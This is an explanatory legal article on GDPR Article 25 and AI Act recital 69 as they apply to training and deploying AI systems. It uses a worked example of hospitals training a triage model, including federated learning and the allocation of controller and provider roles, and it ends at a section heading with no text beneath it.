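# Data protection by design and by default in AI systems

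## What data protection by design and by default means

Data protection by design and by default is a legal duty in the European Union under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). "By design" means that an organisation that decides how to use personal data must build safeguards into that use from the planning stage. "By default" means that the organisation must set its systems to use only the data each purpose needs, unless the person concerned chooses otherwise. The duty applies to paper filing routines and web shops as well as to machine-learning models.

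### The GDPR's basic terms

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since 25 May 2018. It protects individuals when companies and most public bodies process their data, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*. A separate directive governs law enforcement. Companies based outside the EU must also comply when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. "Processing" means nearly anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, combining or deleting it, or training a model on it.

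Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A person can be identifiable without being named, so data protection law still covers patient files with the names deleted if a date of birth, a postcode and a rare diagnosis together point to one person.

The definition is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and other data laws (the Data Omnibus), which the EU has not yet adopted. The member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition.

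The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor processes the data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud company does when it stores a hospital's files. Each member state has one or more independent supervisory authorities, which enforce the GDPR and can impose fines. They agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

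Article 5 contains the principles that every controller must follow:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground for the processing, treat people fairly and be open with them.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified, legitimate purposes and do not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: use only data that are relevant and necessary for the purpose.
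- Accuracy: keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: take responsibility for following the other principles and be able to demonstrate it.

### The three paragraphs of Article 25

A controller could adopt these principles in a policy document while running systems that make compliance impossible. Legislators wrote Article 25 to address this problem. Its full text, in GDPR.eu's *Art. 25 GDPR Data protection by design and by default*, has three paragraphs.

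The first paragraph contains the design duty. The controller must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into effect and integrate the necessary safeguards into the processing. One example is pseudonymisation, which means processing data so that nobody can link them to a person without additional information that is kept separately. Which measures are appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost, the circumstances of the processing and the risks to people.

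The duty starts at "the time of the determination of the means for processing". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) interpret this as the whole period in which the controller decides how the processing will work, including the purchase of software. The "means" range from the architecture of a system to the layout of a screen. A hospital that asks about safeguards only after signing a contract for a new records system has therefore started too late and will probably pay more for the changes.

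After launch, controllers must keep reviewing whether their measures still work as technology and risks change. The EDPB applies this duty to systems older than the GDPR and to work that processors carry out. However, Bygrave (2017) pointed out in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the duty begins only when somebody becomes a controller, which may be long after an engineer elsewhere designed the product. The GDPR only encourages product makers to consider data protection, in recital 78 of its preamble.

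Article 25 does not prescribe encryption, pseudonymisation or any other particular technique, but whatever the controller chooses must be effective, meaning that it produces the intended protection in the processing at hand. The *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, distinguishes between protecting people by telling them about the processing, as a privacy notice does, and protecting them through the way an organisation handles their data, which is what Article 25 concerns.

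The second paragraph contains the default duty. A default is the value a setting has before anyone changes it, and by default the controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies in four respects:

- The amount collected includes the type and level of detail of the data as well as their volume. If an age band is enough, a form should not collect a date of birth.
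- The extent of processing concerns data the controller already holds. Needing an address to deliver a parcel does not justify analysing it for advertising.
- The storage period should end through a built-in routine that deletes the data or anonymises them, which means changing them so that nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used.
- Accessibility covers employees, who should reach only the data their work requires, and also the outside world. A controller may not by default open personal data to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention, so a new social media profile has to start out closed to the general public.

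These limits also apply to off-the-shelf software. The EDPB expects controllers who use it to switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or does not fit their purpose.

Rijo (2026), in *Data protection by design and by default*, recounts an example from the EDPB's guidelines in which an online bookshop's checkout form requires a date of birth and a phone number, though the shop needs neither to sell a book. Dropping those requirements is data protection by default. Customers then provide only what the sale needs, unless they choose to add more, such as a phone number for a text message about the delivery. Data protection by design also covers parts of the shop that customers never see. While planning the shop, the owners might decide to replace names with codes before anyone analyses sales, build a page where customers can correct their details, and test both regularly. The two duties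 overlap because deciding what the form requires is also part of designing the shop.

Bygrave described the default duty as keeping data "lean and locked up", and considered it more concerned with results than the design duty, which is largely about process. He also noted that Article 25(2) of the GDPR does not repeat the qualifying factors listed in Article 25(1), such as cost, so the default duty appears to be unqualified. The EDPB, however, treats the same factors as relevant to the design of default settings. Even on that reading, cost cannot excuse a default that collects unnecessary data.

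The third paragraph lets a controller use an approved certificate as "an element to demonstrate compliance" with the other two paragraphs. A supervisory authority weighs the certificate as evidence and can still find a violation.

### From voluntary principles to a binding duty

Computer scientists developed the idea before legislators did. Dewitte, in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, traces it to the cryptographer David Chaum, who published methods for anonymous communication and untraceable payment in the early 1980s. Such tools later became known as privacy-enhancing technologies, technical measures that reduce the use of personal data while keeping a system useful. The term is usually traced to a 1995 report by the Dutch data protection authority and the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, in Canada. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, wrote that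 the two offices coined it there. Dewitte is more cautious about this account because the techniques are over a decade older than the report, which dealt only with separating a user's identity from the use of a system.

Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, developed the term "privacy by design" in the 1990s for a broader approach that also covers business practices and physical infrastructure. In an early project in 1997, her office worked with the developers of Highway 407, an Ontario toll road that identifies vehicles electronically to bill them. By her account, the project produced the world's first anonymous billing accounts for such a road. She later condensed the approach into seven voluntary principles: act before harm occurs, make privacy the default, embed it in the design, keep full functionality, secure data from collection to deletion, stay open to independent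 checks, and respect the user. In 2010 an international conference of data protection commissioners endorsed privacy by design and invited regulators to promote it in legislation.

The GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, already contained a weaker version of the idea. Its Recital 46 referred to protective measures both when a system is designed and when it runs, but "particularly in order to maintain security". Bygrave observed that security is necessary for data protection but not sufficient. A perfectly secure database can still hold far more about people than anyone needs. German law went further by requiring information systems to aim at processing as little personal data as possible.

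In *I v Finland* (2008), a woman with HIV suspected that unauthorised people had read her file at a public hospital, which kept no adequate log of who had opened which record. Finnish law allowed her to claim compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough and that she was owed "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place. The court never used the phrase "data protection by design", but it is hard to provide that protection without something like it.

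The EU's data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, told the Commission that the directive had not done enough to build privacy into technology, and asked for a binding principle. The GDPR includes one, but it binds controllers and not the technology designers the authorities had also wanted to cover.

The European Data Protection Supervisor uses "privacy by design" for the broad idea, with its ethical ambitions, and "data protection by design" for the specific legal obligation in Article 25 of the GDPR, though writers often treat the two as the same. Violators of Article 25 can be fined, but no one can fine a company for falling short of Cavoukian's privacy by design principles. Article 25 also specifies who must act and ties the required measures to the rest of the GDPR. The two may still be similarly demanding. Cavoukian presented her principles as going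 well beyond the standard rules of fair information handling, but Bygrave argued that the GDPR's rules are stricter than the ones she probably had in mind.

Article 25 made the principle binding but did not define it precisely. Dewitte reports that legal scholars often complain the article is too vague to enforce meaningfully, and Bygrave said its legal language is like encryption to engineers without legal training. The criticism of the wording is fair. The EDPB's guidelines have since added some of the missing detail, but they cannot specify which measure a particular system needs.

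### The United Kingdom's version

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR, with an Article 25 that was at first nearly identical to the European one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a provision on children, in force since 5 February 2026. When an online service is likely to attract children, the controller must now consider how best to protect and support them in using it. It must also take into account that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, and that their needs differ by age and stage of development. The provision does not apply to preventive or counselling services. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator, updated its guidance *Children and the UK GDPR* in May 2026 to reflect the Act.

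### Training a model, and where personal data appear

To apply this to AI, one needs to know where personal data appear in a model's life cycle. In an invented example, three hospitals and a software company want to build a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Hospital A has 6,000 patient records, hospital B has 3,000 and hospital C has 1,000. Each record contains what staff noted on the patient's arrival, such as age, pulse and symptoms, and the urgency level they assigned. These are health data, one of the special categories for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions.

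A model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple model for this task might have a few dozen, while a large language model like those behind chatbots has billions. The training data are the examples used to adjust the parameters, here up to 10,000 records. During training, a program puts the details from a record into the formula, compares the resulting score with the urgency level that staff assigned, and calculates a change to each parameter, called an update, to reduce the error.

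Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and calculates urgency as *w* × *x*, where *x* is the patient's pulse divided by a normal resting pulse. With *w* = 2 and *x* = 1.2, the score is 2.4. Staff had rated this patient 3, so the squared error is (2.4 − 3)² = 0.36. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2.4 − 3) × 1.2 = −1.44, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The program moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is one tenth, *w* rises by 0.144 to 2.144. The score rises to about 2.57 and the squared error falls to about 0.18. Real training usually averages the slope over a batch of records and repeats the step many thousands of times.

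The patient records are clearly personal data. The update of 0.144 was also calculated from one patient's pulse and urgency level, and someone who knows the formula may be able to work backwards from an update to the data behind it. The finished parameters are the starting values plus all the updates, so they can also contain information from the records. Large models in particular sometimes retain individual training examples in a form that others can recover, which researchers call memorisation. Deleting the 10,000 records after training would not remove this information from the parameters.

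The system handles more personal data once the model is in use. A nurse enters the details of a new patient, who may never have appeared in the training data. With a chatbot, the input is the prompt, and people put many kinds of information into prompts, including facts about their relatives and colleagues. The output can also be personal data. An urgency level attached to a named patient is information about that patient even when it is wrong. If the software company keeps inputs and outputs to train its next version, it may be using them for a purpose the patients never expected.

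The ICO's *Data protection by design*, part of an audit toolkit for AI, says organisations should build data protection into a system from the design stage and throughout its life, and record why they adopted or rejected particular technical approaches. The hospitals and the company make the first such choice before any training, when they decide whether the 10,000 records need to leave the hospitals at all.

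## What recital 69 of the AI Act says and what legal force it has

The hospitals and the software company could gather the 10,000 patient records in one place and train the model there, or leave the records where they are and send the training program to each hospital. Recital 69 of the EU's AI Act lists technology that allows the second approach among the ways to comply with data protection principles.

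The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force in August 2024. Fazlioglu (2026) describes it in *EU AI Act* as a product safety law, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

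A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble to an EU law, where the legislature gives its reasons before the articles begin. The AI Act has 180 of them.

### The text, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Recital 69* gives the official wording in three sentences. The first requires protection for people's privacy and data "throughout the entire lifecycle of the AI system". A lifecycle runs from the collection of training data through training, testing and use to the system's shutdown.

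The AI Act covers only part of that span. Its Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Other EU law governs that early work, so the patients' protection comes mainly from the GDPR while the company is training the triage model. The AI Act affects this stage indirectly, because a high-risk system can enter the market only if its training data met certain quality requirements.

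The middle sentence names two principles, data minimisation and data protection by design and by default, which apply "as set out in Union data protection law". The AI Act therefore uses the existing principles and does not define its own. For most organisations, they are set out in Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR, while police forces and EU institutions have separate data protection laws with similar rules. The principles apply whenever someone processes personal data, whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

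The recital's last sentence lists measures that providers "may" take to comply, beginning with anonymisation and encryption. Successfully anonymised data falls outside data protection law, while encrypted patient records are still personal data for anyone who has the key. Encryption protects the records from thieves and eavesdroppers, but ordinary training software has to decrypt them before it can use them.

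The sentence then adds technology that permits "algorithms to be brought to the data". Developers usually copy data to their own computers and train there. Here, each hospital would instead run the company's program on its own records and return only updates, like the change of 0.144 in the earlier example. This is called federated learning: several sites train one model together, and each keeps its own data. The recital does not name federated learning, so it also allows other arrangements. For instance, a single hospital might let the company's program run inside a locked-down computer system and release only the finished model.

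Such technology allows training without "the transmission between parties or copying of the raw or structured data themselves". Raw data are data as first recorded, such as a nurse's free-text note or the signal from a heart monitor. Structured data sit in defined fields, such as a table with columns for age and pulse. "Copying" more likely refers to copies that end up with other organisations, since a computer must load at least a temporary copy of the data into memory to train on them. Read literally, the word would cover even a duplicate on the hospital's own training server.

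Updates are neither raw nor structured patient data in this sense, so a system can fit the description even if its updates reveal information about patients.

The recital closes with the words "without prejudice to the requirements on data governance", so those requirements, mainly the rules in Article 10 of the AI Act on data quality for high-risk systems, still apply in full. A company that trains a high-risk system on hospital records must still check the quality of the data, even if the records never leave the hospitals.

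### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no equivalent of recital 69. The European Parliament added one, numbered 45a, in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex publishes these amendments next to the Commission's text.

Parliament probably adapted this wording from the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Data Act, a law on access to data and data sharing. Recital 8 of that proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)68*, contains almost the same phrases about bringing algorithms to the data. However, the Data Act refers to pseudonymisation where Parliament wrote "anonymisation", which is much harder to achieve.

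Negotiations with the member states then altered Parliament's version in several places:

| | Parliament's recital 45a (2023) | Final recital 69 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When the principles matter | "Essential" when processing carries significant risks to fundamental rights | "Applicable" to any processing of personal data |
| Who takes the measures | Providers and users | Providers |
| Standard for the measures | "State-of-the-art" | None stated |
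| Status of the listed measures | "Should include" | "May include" |
| Availability of the technology | "Increasingly available" | No comment |
| What the technology allows | "Valuable insights" without transmission or "unnecessary copying" | Training of AI systems without transmission or copying |
| Data governance | No reference | The AI Act's requirements still apply |

The change from "should include" to "may include" turned a recommendation into a set of examples. Parliament's wording, read strictly, recommended anonymisation, encryption and on-site training together, which would rarely make sense. If the hospitals could fully anonymise their records, they would have far less reason to keep them on the premises.

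Even so, if recital 69 had used "should", a supervisory authority could have cited it as the legislature's view of normal practice, and a company that pooled patient data would have had to explain why it departed from that practice. Because the recital uses "may", a provider that protects the data effectively by other means does not depart from it.

Removing "users" from the recital had less effect. The final Act calls them deployers, such as a hospital that buys a finished triage system. If the hospital is a controller, Article 25 of the GDPR binds it anyway. It is a greater problem that recital 69 mentions only providers, because they are not always controllers and so Article 25 does not always bind them.

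The negotiators strengthened the text in one respect. Parliament had called the principles essential where processing involves significant risks, which might have suggested that they matter less elsewhere. The final wording drops that condition, in line with the GDPR, which sets no such threshold for data minimisation.

### What a recital can do in EU law

Recitals do not bind anyone on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to a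 provision's wording.

Within those limits, a recital can still strongly influence how a court interprets a provision. *Planet49* (2019) concerned a German company that ran an online promotional lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box for consent to cookies, small files that track what people do on the web. The GDPR's definition of consent requires a "clear affirmative action" but does not expressly settle whether leaving a tick in place is enough. Recital 32 excludes pre-ticked boxes, and the court cited it when it held that the company had not obtained valid consent.

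Recital 69 is a weaker tool than recital 32. It lists on-site training only as a possibility, so a company that trains a model on pooled records does not contradict it. Recital 32 also explains an article in its own regulation, whereas using recital 69 to interpret Article 25 of the GDPR means applying a statement from a 2024 product safety law to a 2016 data protection law. Courts look at related legislation when they interpret a provision, but usually give it less weight than the provision's own preamble.

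### The two Omnibus laws and their timetable

The EU has since amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It changes many articles and several annexes but does not change recital 69 (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

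The main practical change is a delay. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and some member states had not set up the necessary authorities. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage.
- From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

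The three hospitals' model would fall under Annex III. Since triage software can also be a medical device, the company would need to check early which date applies to its product. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

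Article 25 of the GDPR already applies to the hospitals, including while they plan a system that the AI Act's high-risk rules will not cover until the end of 2027.

The Data Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, has progressed more slowly. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its negotiating mandate, including provisions on AI training and pseudonymisation, on 21 October 2026. Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two can negotiate a final text with the Commission. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reported that Parliament was expected to do so in February 2027, and stressed that any line could still change. That date may be optimistic, because two weeks before the Council's agreement, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

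### Binding provisions on the same ground

Several articles of the AI Act do bind, and they cover some of the same matters as recital 69.

Under Article 2(7), EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act, and the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, with two exceptions. These are Article 59 and Article 4a, which allows the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The AI Omnibus added Article 4a to replace the narrower Article 10(5), which was one of the original exceptions. Outside Articles 4a and 59, complying with the AI Act does not excuse a provider from Article 25 of the GDPR.

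Annex V lists what a provider must include in the EU declaration of conformity, the signed document in which the provider takes responsibility for a high-risk system's compliance with the legal requirements. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must include a statement that the system complies with the GDPR and the related data protection laws (SpringLex, *Annex V EU declaration of conformity*, point 5). The AI Omnibus did not change this point.

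The statement fits awkwardly with the GDPR, which regulates what controllers and processors do with data, so software alone cannot comply with it. If the software company signed the declaration and a hospital then kept every patient's input for twenty years without a reason, the hospital would be in breach however well the company had built the product. The statement still gives the company a strong reason to include deletion routines and access controls, since it could hardly sign in good faith for a system that made compliance impossible.

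**Article 26(9)** of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions when they carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. This assessment is a written study of the risks to people, which controllers must complete before high-risk processing. A hospital that buys a triage system, for example, may know little about how the provider trained it or where it fails, and the AI Act obliges the provider to include this kind of information in the instructions.

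The AI Omnibus left Article 26(9) unchanged but amended Article 27, which requires some deployers to also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. They may now refer to the relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, or copy them in, instead of writing the same analysis twice. Impact assessments are one of the few places where deployers have to record design choices such as on-site training, so the link between the two documents may be useful.

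Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which developers build and test AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. Reusing personal data to train a model can require a separate legal justification. For example, hospitals collect records to treat patients, and training a model on those records needs its own justification. Article 59 can provide that justification inside a sandbox for projects that serve a substantial public interest in listed areas, including public health.

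The developer must meet every condition to reuse the data, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.59*. It must need personal data because anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) would not be sufficient. It must monitor the project for high risks to the people concerned. It must also keep the data in an isolated and protected computing environment under its control, allow access only to authorised persons, and delete the data when the project or the retention period ends. The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used.

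These conditions are in effect binding requirements for data protection by design, but they apply only to projects that rely on Article 59. The European Commission's *Recital 140* confirms that the rest of the GDPR continues to apply inside a sandbox. The AI Omnibus did not rewrite the conditions, but it amended Article 57, which requires data protection authorities to take part in supervising sandbox projects that use personal data.

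None of these four provisions requires anyone to bring algorithms to the data. Article 59 even permits an environment that the developer controls, so the records may well leave the hospitals. The closest binding equivalent is a condition in Article 4a that forbids passing sensitive data to other parties during bias checks. The legislature evidently could put a ban on transmission in an article when it wanted one.

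### Whether recital 69 adds anything to the GDPR

One can read recital 69 as only a reminder of the GDPR, because the principles it names apply "as set out" in data protection law and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. Deleting the recital would not remove any duty from providers, deployers or controllers.

Recital 69 adds no duties to those in the GDPR, but it does give an example that the GDPR lacks. Article 25 of the GDPR names pseudonymisation as a possible measure, but neither that article nor the GDPR's own recital on the subject mentions training a model without collecting the data. In recital 69, the legislature acknowledges that this technology can help an organisation comply.

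The more ambitious reading connects that acknowledgement to the "state of the art", which Article 25 requires controllers to take into account when they choose measures. The EDPB interprets this term in its guidelines as current progress in technology that is available on the market. On this reading, if the EU legislature listed on-site training as a compliance measure in 2024, a controller can no longer dismiss it as purely academic. *Planet49* supports this to some extent, since the court used a concrete example from a recital to apply an abstract term.

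The drafting history makes it hard to argue that recital 69 certifies the technology as state of the art. Parliament's version contained the words "state-of-the-art" and "increasingly available", but the final text omits both. The negotiators may have had other reasons for cutting them. The adopted Data Act retains both ideas in the passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 8*. That passage is a better citation for showing that the legislature considered the technology available, though it concerns data sharing and not AI training in particular.

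A sentence in a 2024 recital also cannot settle which techniques are in fact state of the art, and it will become less informative every year, because the answer depends on what works at the time and for the task. For example, a technique may be mature for small models that use tables of patient data but impractical for a very large language model.

Suppose the three hospitals send all 10,000 records to the company and a supervisory authority investigates. Whether recital 69 is only a reminder or also evidence of the state of the art, the authority will ask if pooling the records was appropriate given the technology, the cost and the risks to patients. If the recital is also evidence, the hospitals will find it harder to reply that they had not thought of on-site training. They would not automatically lose under either reading. They could argue, for example, that hospital C, with 1,000 records,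 had no computers or staff for on-site training, and that the company protected the pooled data well.

The most defensible position between the two readings is that recital 69 is good evidence that developers of AI systems should consider training where the data are, but poor evidence that they have to do so. It makes sense for developers who decide against the technique to record their reasons. The EDPB and the Commission have announced joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which could clarify the point, but appear not to have published them by early December 2026.

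## Who has to comply: developers, deployers and makers of AI products

The GDPR applies to a company because of what it decides about personal data, while the AI Act applies because of its place in the supply chain, so a company can be covered by only one of them. If the software company trained its triage model on invented patient records, sold it as a program for hospitals to install and never handled a real record, it would be a provider under the AI Act but have no role under the GDPR.

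Article 25 of the GDPR binds controllers. Recital 78 only encourages the makers of products, services and applications to consider data protection in their designs and to make sure that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. Article 25 does not bind processors either, though they must follow the controller's documented instructions and keep the data secure. Rijo notes that, under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller is responsible for the work of its processors and their subcontractors.

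Recital 69 of the AI Act refers to providers. *RGPD vs AIR* (Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión, 2024) quotes the Act's definition of a provider, which includes organisations that supply a system free of charge or put it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds an AI tool for its own wards is therefore both provider and deployer.

### Roles in five common arrangements

The table applies when the training data and the later inputs include personal data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. An interface is a connection that a company uses to send prompts to a model on someone else's computers. Open weights are parameters that anyone can download.

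| Arrangement | Controller | Processor | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a model on data scraped from the web | The laboratory | A cloud company that stores the data for it | The laboratory, once it markets the model | Nobody during training |
| A company fine-tunes a bought model on its customers' data | The company for the fine-tuning, the original developer for the original training | The seller, if it runs the fine-tuning on the company's instructions | The original developer for the model, the company for a system it builds under its own name | The company, if it uses the system |
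| A company uses a model through an interface | The company, for its prompts and the outputs | The model's operator, while it follows the company's instructions | The operator for the model, the company for a system it builds under its own name | The company |
| A vendor sells software it never runs | The customer | Nobody, unless the customer hires a host | The vendor | The customer |
| A publisher releases open weights | The publisher for the training, each user for its own use | Nobody, unless a user hires a host | The publisher for the model, others for systems they build under their own names | Each organisation that uses a system |

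Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing, even if its contract calls it a processor. This matters most when a company uses a model through an interface. The model's operator is a processor while it answers a prompt on the customer's behalf, but if it keeps the prompt to train its next model for its own benefit, it is a controller for the training.

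A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 25 of the GDPR. This happens if the deployer puts its own name on such a system, modifies it substantially, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank its emergency patients would take on the provider's duties. Fine-tuning alone seldom makes a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold for this: fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

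Publishers of open weights often do not know who uses their models. If a model still contains personal data, publishing it may disclose those data, and the publisher is the controller for the disclosure. The AI Act exempts many openly licensed models from the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, so those companies may know less about the model than paying customers of a paid model would.

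In the last two rows, the party that made the main design choices is not a controller when someone else uses the product. In federated learning, by contrast, a company may be a controller even if it never sees a patient record.

### When the company sends the model and the hospitals compute

If the software company and the three hospitals choose federated learning, the company could still be a controller of data it has never held. The Court of Justice has confirmed in several cases that this is possible.

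In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The court held that the company was a joint controller because it chose criteria for the statistics and so helped to decide the purposes and means. It also said that joint controllers do not each need access to the personal data. It reached a similar result in *Jehovan todistajat* (2018) for a religious community whose members took notes on the people they visited, even though the community itself might never see the notes.

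*IAB Europe* (2024) is closer to federated learning. An advertising association had written a technical standard for recording people's consent choices on websites and sharing them in coded form. The court held that the association could be a joint controller with its members if it influenced the processing for its own purposes, even without direct access to the data. A training program usually controls more of the processing than such a standard does, because it determines which fields the computer reads and what it calculates and sends back.

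A hospital also cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the technical work to the company. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), a Lithuanian public health body asked a company to develop a COVID-19 app but never acquired it. The court held that the health body could be a controller even though it had not processed any data itself, because it had taken part in deciding what the app was for and how it would work. The outcome could have been different if the health body had expressly objected before the app became available to the public. The court added that joint control does not require a formal agreement between the parties.

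The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* separate controllers from processors by distinguishing essential from non-essential means. Essential means include which data to use, about whom, for how long and who may see them. A processor may choose non-essential means, such as the software or the details of security. Two parties can be joint controllers even if they decide separately, provided their decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both.

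How this applies to the hospitals depends on the deal:

- **The company wants a product to sell.** It decides that the model will use age, pulse, symptoms and urgency level from five years of records. The hospitals agree to take part in return for free use of the finished system. The company has set a purpose and essential means, while the hospitals have decided to make their patients' records available for it. They are very probably joint controllers of the training.
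- **The hospitals want a model for their own wards.** They write the specification and hire the company to combine the updates. The hospitals are joint controllers with each other. The company is a processor if the updates are personal data, and becomes a controller if it uses them for a product of its own.
- **The company only licenses the training software.** The hospitals set it up and run it without the company's involvement. The company is then neither controller nor processor.

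In the first deal, a hospital could hardly claim to be just a processor that computes on the company's instructions, because it collected the records to treat patients and had to decide for itself whether to allow a new use.

Joint control covers only the operations that the parties decide together. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, the company and the hospitals share responsibility for selecting the fields, training locally and combining the updates. Each hospital alone is responsible for its ordinary patient files and for its later decision to use the finished model on a new patient.

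Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree openly on who is responsible for what and to make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. For this project, the agreement should at least settle who informs patients, who answers their requests, who checks what the updates reveal and who can stop the training. Whatever its terms, patients can still exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers.

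The court noted in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that joint responsibility need not be equal. Even so, if an update from hospital C exposes a patient, the patient may be able to claim the full damage from hospital A, which would then have to recover the other hospitals' shares from them. Hospital A escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event. It has a stronger case if the hospitals agreed on a protection for updates and hospital C switched it off without telling anyone than if they never discussed protection.

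As a joint controller, the company must comply with Article 25 itself. It must design the training program to read only necessary fields and to limit what the updates disclose. Federated learning lets the company see less data, but it does not reduce the company's legal responsibility for the training it helped to plan.

### What a buyer can do about somebody else's design

Suppose a fourth hospital buys the finished triage system. It is a controller for its use of the system but had no say in the training data, the parameters or the logging. The purchase is its main opportunity to influence the design, since the EDPB counts procurement as part of the design stage. The EDPB's guidelines warn against choosing suppliers whose systems do not allow the controller to comply. They recommend a contract clause requiring the supplier to report changes in the state of the art that could affect the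 protection. Recital 78 adds that public tenders should take data protection by design and by default into account, which helps a public hospital justify such requirements to bidders.

The hospital could ask for these terms:

- The vendor may not keep inputs or use them for training without a separate agreement.
- Staff can set deletion periods and access rights without paying for custom work.
- The vendor discloses where the training data came from, the legal ground for using them and how it tested the model for memorisation.
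- The vendor reports new versions in advance, and any finding by a court or authority against the model without delay.

The provider of a high-risk system must include some of this information in its instructions, but the AI Act also gives the buyer duties that depend on the vendor's design. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión note that deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The vendor usually decides what the logs contain. If every entry contains complete patient details, the hospital will hold a second copy of them for at least six months. A buyer should examine the log format before signing. Under the Act as published in 2024, public authorities that use certain high-risk systems must also submit a summary of their impact assessment to a public database, so patients may see a poor explanation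 of these choices.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) covers the use of models that somebody else trained unlawfully. The EDPB expects an organisation to make an appropriate assessment before using such a model, including checking the source of the data and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. The assessment should be more detailed where the risks to people are higher. The provider's declaration of conformity under the AI Act is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

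If the triage model had been trained on records collected without a legal ground, the fourth hospital would be in a much better position with a file of questions and answers than with only the vendor's signature. The unlawful collection would not affect the hospital's use of the model if the model is anonymous, but anonymity has to be tested separately.

These checks depend on the vendor's cooperation. A hospital group may get answers about training data from a small software company, but a dentist considering a standard transcription tool has little chance of changing its terms. The dentist can refuse to buy it, but that helps only if a better product exists.

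### The proposal to bind makers

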